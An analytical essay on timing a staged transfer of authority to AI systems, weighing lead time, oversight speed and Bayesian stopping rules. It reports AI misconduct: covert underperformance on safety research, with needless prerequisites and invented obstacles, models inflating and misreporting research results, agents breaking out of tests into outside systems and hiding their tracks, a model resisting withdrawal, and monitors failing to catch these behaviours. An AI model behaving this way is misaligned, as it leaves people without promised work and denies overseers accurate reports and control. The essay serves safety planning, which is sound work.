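AI systems might manage this. They could think 50 times as fast as people, and using 100,000 of them in place of 1,000 researchers might multiply output by another 10 to 20. Working around the clock would roughly triple it. Multiplied together, these guesses give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, so the AI could fall somewhat short of them and still be fast enough. Most of that margin disappears if the company spends two of its three months on testing, because the AI then has to work 300 to 1,500 times as fast as people.

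Close oversight would make such speeds impossible. People checking this research have to learn new techniques and develop new intuitions, which is about as hard as doing the research. Better oversight methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, might allow a tenfold speed-up. Three months at that speed would yield two and a half years of research, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the company needs. So the company would have to let the AI work largely unchecked.

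Greenblatt would choose a model barely capable of the job, because an unchecked AI that is scheming could take over. Such a model also takes less time to train, which leaves more time for the company to evaluate it and for the AI to act.

The argument depends heavily on the figure of 25 to 125 years of research, which is a guess. If dealing with the rival took only two years of research, a closely supervised AI working eight times as fast as people could do it in three months, and the company would not need to transfer authority. The argument also requires the AI to be about as good as human experts at vague, hard-to-check questions. A noticeably weaker AI might end up with wrong answers however long it worked.

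The preference for small models depends on the idea that larger ones are more likely to scheme. The diagram's author thinks this is probable but not certain. Many models may learn to scheme because people grade their training tasks badly. If larger models can learn from fewer examples, developers could train them on a small set of excellent tasks and grade each one more carefully. In that case, spending more of the lead on training could make the AI more trustworthy as well as more capable.

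Waiting too long can leave a company relying on the model it has least reason to trust. Suppose the company plans to leave its AI two months to do the work, but evaluation overruns by a month. The AI can no longer finish in time, so the company trains a stronger model. Training uses up more of the lead, so the new model must be stronger still, and the company has less time to find out whether it is scheming. The company can avoid this by turning to the fallback once the original AI no longer has time to finish.

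In the diagram, a takeover after one month counts as no worse than one after six, but an early takeover rules out any rescue that might have come later. Governments might agree to slow down, the rival might suffer a setback, or the company might get lucky. If the chance of such a rescue is 2 percent a month, waiting another five months would avert about 10 percent of the catastrophes that a hostile AI would otherwise have caused. On the other hand, a rival could steal a powerful model during the wait and wipe out most of the lead.

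Companies could also make better use of the lead by improving AI's ability to reason about vague questions. A smaller model could then do the delegated work, leaving more time for evaluation. Companies may neglect this because such reasoning is hard to grade and brings in less money than programming. However, an AI that reasons better may also be better at deceiving people or helping someone seize power. It might also discover a conflict between its goals and its developers' that a less reflective AI would never have noticed.

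The diagram's author thinks Greenblatt's arguments are probably broadly right but is suspicious of the whole method because its conclusions require many assumptions to hold at once, depend on numbers nobody knows, and may leave out something crucial. The author suggests people might do better following simple rules, such as being transparent and not doing things they expect to directly cause a catastrophe. Similar doubts apply to the invented example of the lead, which is more useful for seeing how the answer changes than for choosing a date.

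### Unplanned drift and deliberate stages

According to the roadmap, a gradual shift of responsibility is likely to be riskier than a clear, planned handoff. But it predicts that in practice companies will make AI more capable too quickly and transfer authority too late because they want to keep people involved. People would then be too slow to follow what was happening, and AI would take charge without anyone having decided that it should.

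This is a strong argument against drift. Nobody tests the AI at the point where its authority becomes dangerous, because nobody has identified that point. The company uses up its lead without deciding what to use it for. Drift is also likely to produce Kokotajlo's "worst of both worlds", with slow human decisions and an AI that nobody can stop.

The argument does not apply in the same way to deliberate stages, which are gradual but chosen and reviewed one by one. The roadmap's phases are gradual in this sense, since AI does more and more of the safety research before it receives full authority. Stages become drift if the AI acquires powers that nobody listed, if reviews always end in approval, or if the company keeps training stronger models and never decides which one it is testing.

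Deliberate stages use up lead. If each review takes a week, four reviews take almost a month, or about a third of a three-month lead. A company in that position probably has time for only one or two stages.

A stage delays the necessary work less if the AI does some of it while people test the AI. Redwood Research gives the example of AI systems that people can trust with everything except strategy. People could make the strategic choices themselves until a later AI was ready to take over. In the six-month example, suppose each month of such a stage achieves as much against outside risk as a quarter of a month after the transfer. The best length of time to wait before the transfer then rises from 4.2 to 5.6 months, and the chance of success rises from 83 to 87 percent.

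### Lengthening the lead by agreement

All these calculations take the lead as fixed, but governments could lengthen it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Greenblatt is one of its six named authors. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the EA Forum, explains that the plan is attractive because each country could gain confidence in its systems without worrying that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

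The two governments would have to verify that both were keeping the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how they could restrict chip sales to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of the total. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo adds that companies should disclose everything except the trained models, so that outsiders can check their work.

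One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers might publish a method for producing superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres much less useful. Plan A is meant to slow progress on such methods, but the reader wanted penalties for sharing new knowledge. In reply, someone from the project was open to stricter rules but warned that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

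Politics may be a bigger obstacle than verification. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that inspectors cannot settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be most likely to refuse. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different agreement and accepts that it would give up the American lead, arguing that a race would be more dangerous. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who would probably not listen.

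Giving up the lead matters most if the agreement collapses. Suppose a company with a six-month lead supports an agreement that would give it as much time as a 12-month lead, but if the agreement fails, rivals will be only one month behind. In the earlier example, the chance of success is 83 percent without an agreement, 95 percent if it holds and 54 percent if it fails. The company should support the agreement only if it has at least a 71 percent chance of holding. That threshold would be lower if researchers made the AI safer before the collapse, because they would keep what they had learned after losing the lead.

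## Choosing signals to speed up, hold or halt

A developer's lead, the danger outside and the planners' confidence in an AI can all change while a stage is running. Planners can respond by speeding up (bringing the next step forward), holding (leaving the AI's authority as it is) or halting (withdrawing authority and turning to the fallback). Most news justifies none of these responses, so planners need to know which observations do.

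### What makes a signal useful

A useful signal is more likely to appear in some of the situations planners are trying to tell apart than in others. It also arrives before the next decision, could change that decision and is hard to fake.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a signal in one situation divided by its probability in another. Suppose planners are 80 percent confident that an AI is trustworthy, which gives odds of 4 to 1, and then discover that it hid a mistake. If 10 percent of trustworthy AIs and 40 percent of untrustworthy ones would hide a mistake during a stage, the likelihood ratio is 10/40, or 1/4. The odds fall to 1 to 1, which means the planners are now 50 percent confident. If their fallback has a 60 percent chance of success, they should now use it.

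Planners can also learn from the absence of a signal. If they would have noticed any hidden mistake, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, and raises their confidence to 86 percent.

A weaker warning might not change the decision. These planners should turn to the fallback once the odds that the AI is trustworthy fall below 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. For a single warning to move them that far, it has to be at least 2.7 times as likely from an untrustworthy AI as from a trustworthy one. A warning that is only twice as likely leaves them 67 percent confident that the AI is trustworthy, which is still above the threshold. Two such warnings would be enough if they were independent, but two news stories about the same incident count as one warning.

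An AI's own account of its work is the easiest signal for it to fake. Records it cannot edit are harder to fake, and so are comparisons between tasks when the AI does not know what people are comparing.

### Covert underperformance on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report at length. Researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly when the researchers switched to another model.

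OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

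A score of 10 percent would mean little by itself, because the tasks might just be hard. It becomes a useful signal when compared with the score on the other kind of research, because an AI that worked equally well on both would be unlikely to produce such a gap.

OpenAI then checked whether open refusals or stated decisions to withhold help explained the result:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
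|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Ethical doubts therefore seem connected to the poor work, even when the model never wrote down a decision to do less. Some tasks could look harmful out of context. In one, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, and Astra chose not to fix code that would have helped them. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, which is easier to explain by excessive caution than by a plan to obstruct safety research. OpenAI found no evidence of such a plan, but it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

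Excessive caution is a less worrying explanation, but it does not excuse the concealment. The AI researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that an aligned model could simply tell the user it did not want to help.

OpenAI has not found the cause of the gap. It grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work. One of the graders scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full help. The gap also disappeared when researchers removed the effect of one training dataset from the finished model, but further experiments did not show that this dataset alone caused it.

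This should concern planners of a staged transfer, because they may depend on AI for the safety research that is supposed to justify the next step. In Gan's model, the first month of a pause is worth 0.117, but it would be worth about 0.069 if safety research went 40 percent more slowly and nothing else changed. Planners who did not notice the shortfall could also conclude that a promising safety method had failed.

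The sensible response is to hold. Planners could move safety research to a model that shows no gap and give Astra no further authority until it passes the paired test. They should not rely on ordinary alignment scores or monitors to reveal the problem. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and at Astra's launch in September, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

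### Delegated research and overstated results

AI agents may also do poor research because they cannot yet do better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude Opus 4.8, and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

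The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

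The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It never saw a good paper on either question, so its record doesn't show whether it would accept one. If it rejects everything, its rejections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence that a paper is bad. Planners who use AI to check AI should therefore test the checker on good work as well as bad.

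*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a measurable result, set by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

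Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol did not mention them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

Kirgis and colleagues, in contrast, found no significant misreporting. Their agents gave up attractive claims when experiments failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was misleading in Epoch AI's study, reported a negative result honestly. The difference may be because Epoch AI's task gave the model a number to raise, but the instructions also differed. In either case, honest reporting on one kind of task is weak evidence of honesty on another.

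Overstatement was common in a larger test. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a review of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. Some of the 114 flawed papers described experiments that never took place, and others reported figures that did not match the experimental logs. In 58 of 64 cases where an agent assessed its own work, reviewers found the assessment too lenient.

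These results favour holding, because weak research is not a sign of hostility and newer models may soon do better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, while six of the nine agents never passed. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the newest, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. For now, planners should compare any AI's report of a safety breakthrough with the logs and repeat the main experiments before acting on it.

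### Unrequested actions and late discovery

An AI can exceed its authority without intending harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

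The instructions make these incidents harder to interpret, because even a well-meaning AI might attack a system that it believed was part of an exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to quit, and attacked an outside machine when it could not. Only 1 percent of its blocks of reasoning included the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party. The incidents are good evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of hostility. They should also count as fewer than four independent signals, because one company built all the tests.

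Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises milder cases that Anthropic reported in October. In most of them, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions had not forbidden it to submit forms, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered it more than two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

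Signals of this kind have already led one developer to hold back a model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October 2026 because the model sometimes continued without permission and misreported its actions. The company also faced a tradeoff, because making a model more persistent stops it from giving up on hard tasks but may also make it more likely to exceed its limits. Planners could therefore mistake a fall in abandoned tasks for progress while the AI was becoming more dangerous.

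Developers have taken anywhere from minutes to months to notice such incidents. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 1*, gives the delay for the second case in this table:

| Incident in 2026 | Time before the developer noticed |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI research model gets out of an offline training run and reaches a public chatbot | 15 minutes, with the run stopped about 2.5 hours later |
| An OpenAI model breaks out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | A week |
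| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | 72 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks an outside machine | About seven months |

Suppose an AI misbehaves once, at a random time during a 90-day stage. If planners find out a week later, there is an 8 percent chance that the stage will end before they know. If they find out 72 days later, the chance is 80 percent. A long delay in detection can therefore make a stage almost useless, even if monitoring eventually catches everything.

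The record of incidents can also change when more transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January attack by Opus 4.6. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial filter, so the search relied partly on the kind of model it was meant to check. Anthropic has also arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

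Information then has to reach the people who decide. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Outside evaluators face longer delays. In *Planned Obsolescence*, one of them describes a period of months when companies were still deciding what to redact and only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the information.

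### The lead, theft and attack ability

Signals about the outside world help planners judge how much time they have. The clearest is a shrinking lead. In the earlier example, a shorter lead is a reason for an earlier transfer, but once the lead is very short, planners with a good fallback should halt and use it.

A rival's own statements are poor evidence of how far behind it is. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A company might exaggerate its progress to attract customers or understate it to avoid attention. Independent tests are harder to fake, but they cover only models the rival has released.

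Rivals can also catch up by copying. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 that it attributed to Alibaba. Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of using them for distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Stealing the trained model would reduce the lead much more, but a competent thief would leave few traces, so finding no theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dedicated group to track rivals' progress, which might notice an improvement that a rival's own research could not explain.

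A company that cannot yet protect its models from theft may do better to hold and improve its security. If a rival has already stolen a dangerous model, however, an AI that could help with defence becomes more valuable, which can be a reason to speed up.

AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks has risen quickly. In April, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. By November, OpenAI was rating two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic has warned that hackers working alone can now mount attacks that used to require state-backed groups. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) adds that the company found five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

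Greater ability does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic stopped every operation in its report, and a rise in known cases can come from better detection. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, highlights Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents have been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5.

Planners should therefore convert news about attack ability into a change in the hazard rate before acting on it. In the break-even example, a rise in that rate from 1 to 2 percent a month would shorten the longest worthwhile stage from 8.2 months to 4.1. If defences improved as fast as attack ability, the hazard rate and the longest worthwhile stage would stay the same.

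### Events that argue both ways

*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. One could conclude that AI has become so dangerous that the world needs trustworthy AI defenders soon, or that developers are nowhere near ready to trust their own AI. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the event raises the estimated risk of waiting and lowers confidence in the AI.

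We can use the break-even model to weigh these effects against each other. The table shows the chance of success for each option, assuming a 60 percent fallback and the same test as before, which 95 percent of trustworthy AIs and 30 percent of untrustworthy ones pass.

| Confidence in the AI | Outside hazard per month | Transfer now | Use the fallback | Three-month stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 80 percent | 60 percent | 84 percent |
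| 80 percent | 3 percent | 80 percent | 60 percent | 79 percent |
| 60 percent | 3 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent | 69 percent |
| 30 percent | 3 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | 55 percent |

If an incident only raises the hazard, transferring at once is slightly better for planners. If it also lowers their confidence to 60 percent, the stage is clearly best, because they now have much more to learn from it. If their confidence falls to 30 percent, they should halt.

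Planners might also learn from the incident that the fallback is worse than they thought. If the fallback had only a 40 percent chance of success, planners with 30 percent confidence should run the stage after all, because running it would raise their chance of success to about 45 percent.

If a rival's AI breaks out, planners should raise their estimate of outside risk. They learn less about their own system than if it had broken out itself, but they still learn something, because developers train their models in similar ways. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had a good deal in common.

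### When a stage stops teaching

Planners also need to notice when they have stopped learning. Before each stage, they can write down how confident they are in the AI and how confident they would be after a pass or a failure. With the test above, planners who start at 80 percent would move to 93 percent after a pass or 22 percent after a failure, an average change of about 21 percentage points. If the false-pass rate were 90 percent, the average change would be only 1.6 points.

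The expected size of the change in planners' confidence is a better guide to how informative a test is than the actual change. Planners who start at 95 percent would move only to 98 percent after a pass, but a failure would lower their confidence to 58 percent, so the test is informative even if the result is a pass. Estimates can also stay the same because people have made up their minds and ignore the results.

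If another stage would barely change anyone's estimate, planners should replace the test or end the stage. They should then transfer authority or use the fallback, whichever is more likely to succeed, so a lack of learning is not itself a reason to trust the AI.

Learning also stops when people can no longer judge the AI's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR had already had trouble estimating how long a software task could be, in hours of human work, before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with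 a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

Tests of character can also lose their value. According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not very informative because the model so often recognised them as tests.

Planners can watch for this by planting known errors in the AI's work each month and counting how many the human reviewers find. They need a baseline from the start of the stage, because experts disagree even about human work. Two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. Planners could also keep a stock of research problems that their own staff have solved but not published. The people who solved them can judge an AI's attempt in unusual detail, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but judging each problem takes days of an expert's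 time.

Reviewers may fall behind because the AI has become better than they are, and such an AI could be very useful against outside dangers. But if it is untrustworthy, reviewers are less likely to find out. Planners should hold until they have another way to check the work, unless outside risk is rising so fast that they must decide on the evidence they already have.

### The signals compared

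In the last column, "evidence" means that researchers or developers have observed the signal in AI systems or in the world, and "argument" means that only reasoning supports its value so far. The recommended responses are all judgments.

| Signal | What it suggests | Response it favours | How it can mislead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does worse on safety research than on matched tasks | Planners cannot rely on it for the research that later stages need | Hold | Excessive caution can look like sabotage | Evidence |
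| The AI overstates its research results | People have to check its reports against the logs | Hold | The same model may be honest on other tasks | Evidence |
| The AI works around restrictions | It is reckless or too persistent | Hold, or halt if it knew the harm was real | It may have believed that it was in a simulation | Evidence |
| The AI secretly prepares to resist withdrawal | It is probably hostile, and people may soon lose the ability to stop it | Halt | A test that invites this behaviour may exaggerate the danger | Argument |
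| Developers discover incidents months later | A clean record is worth less than it seems | Hold | A better search can make a safer AI look worse | Evidence |
| Safety methods keep working as models grow | Alignment is easier than planners feared | Speed up | Developers may have trained the models on situations like the tests | Argument |
| The lead shrinks | Less time remains for testing and for the AI to act | Speed up, or halt if too little time remains | Rivals may misstate their progress | Argument |
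| A rival copies or steals a model | Outside risk is higher and the lead is shorter | Hold and improve security, or speed up if the stolen model is already dangerous | Successful thefts may go unnoticed | Evidence for copying, argument for the response to theft |
| Attack ability rises | The hazard rate may be higher | Speed up, unless the same news lowers trust in the AI | Defences may improve just as fast | Evidence for ability, argument for the hazard |
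| Another stage would barely change anyone's estimate | More time would add only exposure | Change the test, or end the stage by transferring or halting | People may be ignoring the results | Argument |
| Reviewers miss more planted errors | A pass means less than it did before | Hold | The planted errors may have become harder to find | Argument |

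## Writing the rule before the evidence arrives

Planners have to combine many weak signals to decide whether an AI should receive more authority, because a single warning rarely settles the question. If they decide how much each signal counts only after seeing it, they can reach whatever answer they want. A rule written in advance fixes the weight of each signal and the amount of evidence needed to transfer authority or to halt.

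### A running total of evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald solved a similar problem during the Second World War, when military inspectors wanted to accept or reject batches of munitions after as few tests as possible. In Wald's sequential test, inspectors add up the natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios and stop when the total reaches either of two boundaries. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the total measures how far the evidence has moved the odds. For a transfer of authority, the rule would be:

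- Transfer when the total reaches ln((1 − b)/a).
- Halt when the total falls to ln(b/(1 − a)).
- Continue the stage while the total is between them.

Here a is the highest acceptable chance of empowering an untrustworthy AI, and b is the highest acceptable chance of halting a trustworthy one. If a is 5 percent and b is 10 percent, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25.

Suppose planners review an AI's work every week. A trustworthy AI hides a mistake in 10 percent of weeks and an untrustworthy one in 40 percent. A clean week then raises the log odds that the AI is trustworthy by ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.41, and a week with a hidden mistake lowers them by ln(0.40/0.10), or 1.39.

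| Week | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.41 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.81 |
| 3 | Hidden mistake | −0.58 |
| 4 | Clean | −0.17 |
| 5 | Hidden mistake | −1.56 |
| 6 | Clean | −1.15 |
| 7 | Hidden mistake | −2.54: halt |

Planners who started out 80 percent confident in this AI would end up 24 percent confident. An AI with no mistakes on its record would reach the transfer boundary after 8 weeks, and one with a single hidden mistake would reach it after 12.

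A trustworthy AI takes about 12 weeks on average to reach a boundary, and an untrustworthy one about 8. A test of fixed length would need 17 weeks to keep both kinds of error within the same limits, because reviewers could not stop early when the answer was clear.

These figures depend on accurate likelihood ratios and assume that each week's evidence is independent. An untrustworthy AI that hid mistakes in only 10 percent of weeks would reach the transfer boundary 94 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent.

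### Why a rising hazard should narrow the boundaries

Wald's formulas control errors but ignore the danger of waiting. To include it, suppose planners have confidence q in the AI, a fallback with a 60 percent chance of success, and time for one more weekly review, which adds an exposure of e. If they transfer after a clean week and halt after a hidden mistake, their chance of success is

(1 − e)[0.9q + 0.6(0.1q + 0.4(1 − q))].

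The review is worthwhile only if this is greater than both q, the value of transferring now, and 0.6, the value of the fallback.

| Outside hazard per week | Confidence at which one more review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 86 percent |
| 1 percent | 51 to 83 percent |
| 5 percent | 54 to 72 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 to 61 percent |
| 11 percent | None |

Planners who can keep reviewing for many weeks should do so over a wider range, especially when the hazard is low. A higher hazard narrows the range for them too. If they expect the hazard to rise during the stage, they should write down boundaries that move closer together over time.

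On the last possible date, the boundaries meet at 60 percent confidence, where the AI and the fallback are equally good. Planners who start at 80 percent reach that point when their total is −0.98. In the example, they would transfer with 77 percent confidence if their time ran out after week 4, but halt with 46 percent if it ran out after week 5.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a similar result on a longer timescale. In one scenario, the best pause for an AI with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe is 1.3 years, but it falls to 6.6 months if ordinary death rates double when the AI becomes available.

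### Seven possible risks and an imperfect test

That scenario comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once developers have the system they intend to deploy. The risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. Planners should pause for 3.6 months if they know that the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if they know it is 50 percent and 6.3 years if they know it is 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends just as progress slows to the next rate.

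Bostrom then makes the initial risk unknown. It could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and planners consider all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers each possible risk by the same proportion, and planners run a test every time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent. The AI's chance of failing a test equals its current risk.

The average risk starts at 50 percent and has fallen to 40 percent by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers it to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. About every 18 days, planners decide whether to launch the AI or wait. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the last date, and compares it with the best single launch date for planners who run no tests.

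| When the AI becomes available | Average wait before launch, without and with tests | Average risk at launch, without and with tests | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with slower later progress | 3.9 and 5.1 years | 22.9 and 20.6 percent | 3.58 percent |
| Now, with faster later progress | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4 and 16.9 percent | 2.95 percent |
| In 5 years | 1.5 and 3.0 years | 15.1 and 11.5 percent | 1.71 percent |
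| In 20 years | 0.30 and 0.25 years | 4.2 and 4.2 percent | 0.06 percent |

The model measures the gain in welfare, which counts the length and quality of people's lives. These four scenarios include the largest and smallest gains among the eight that Bostrom tried. Even the largest is modest, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attributes partly to rare and insensitive tests. In the first scenario, the tests take place after roughly 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years. They are also poor at separating moderate risks, since an AI with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent. Weekly reviews of an AI at work could provide more information, although Bostrom's figures don't show how much more.

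With a fixed date, planners launch at the same time whatever they find. Under the best policy in the first scenario, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. They never observe the true risk, but more dangerous systems fail tests more often, so planners wait longer to launch them. Because planners are free to ignore the results, testing cannot make the average outcome worse.

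Better information does not always make a launch safer. In the second scenario, tests raise the average risk at launch by 1.5 percentage points but shorten the average wait by about two years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much people value launching two years sooner.

### What "swift to harbor, slow to berth" assumes

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing advanced AI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This conclusion depends on counting only the interests of people alive today. The model assumes they have 40 years left on average and that successful AI would extend this to about 1,400. In its simplest version, launching at once increases their life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above 97 percent. Later versions also assume that life after a successful launch is twice as good,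 and give less weight to more distant years.

Readers of the paper objected to this view of what matters. One pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the view was only one component of a more plausible ethics.

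Planners who give great weight to future generations should generally accept longer delays than Bostrom's tables recommend. They still have reason to prefer a policy that responds to evidence over a fixed date, since the argument for such a policy does not depend on whose lives count.

### Rules for people with different starting beliefs

Wald's test is useful to planners who disagree about how trustworthy an AI is, because its boundaries do not depend on their starting beliefs. Suppose an optimist is 90 percent confident in the AI and a sceptic is 50 percent confident. Their confidence would be 99 and 95 percent at the transfer boundary, and 49 and 10 percent at the halting boundary. If the fallback has a 60 percent chance of success, both would choose to transfer at the first boundary and halt at the second. However, they have to agree on the likelihood ratios, and they may disagree about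 those too.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a different disagreement, between a regulator and a firm. The firm may know more than the regulator and may be more willing to take risks than the public. The firm learns about a technology by waiting and by expanding it, but it cannot undo the expansion. The rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more.

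The regulator sets the cap by working out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge. The firm may go more slowly. If a firm that is more eager than the public to expand the technology holds back, the public should want it to hold back too. The public therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the regulator controlled the technology directly. In a staged transfer, the cap could be the largest share of full authority that an AI may hold by a given month.

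The speed limit does not resolve disagreement about the AI itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the firm start with the same beliefs about whether the technology is dangerous. Two regulators with different beliefs would calculate different caps.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Planners could instead promise to limit both danger and delay. Gan studies a rule that combines a cap on the monthly hazard with a one-year limit on the delay in reaching any level of capability. The cap is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

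Planners can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. If researchers learned nothing about safety, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so they have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimates, each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, for a total of 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so planners have 30 months. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, the halvings take longer than that and no rule can keep both promises.

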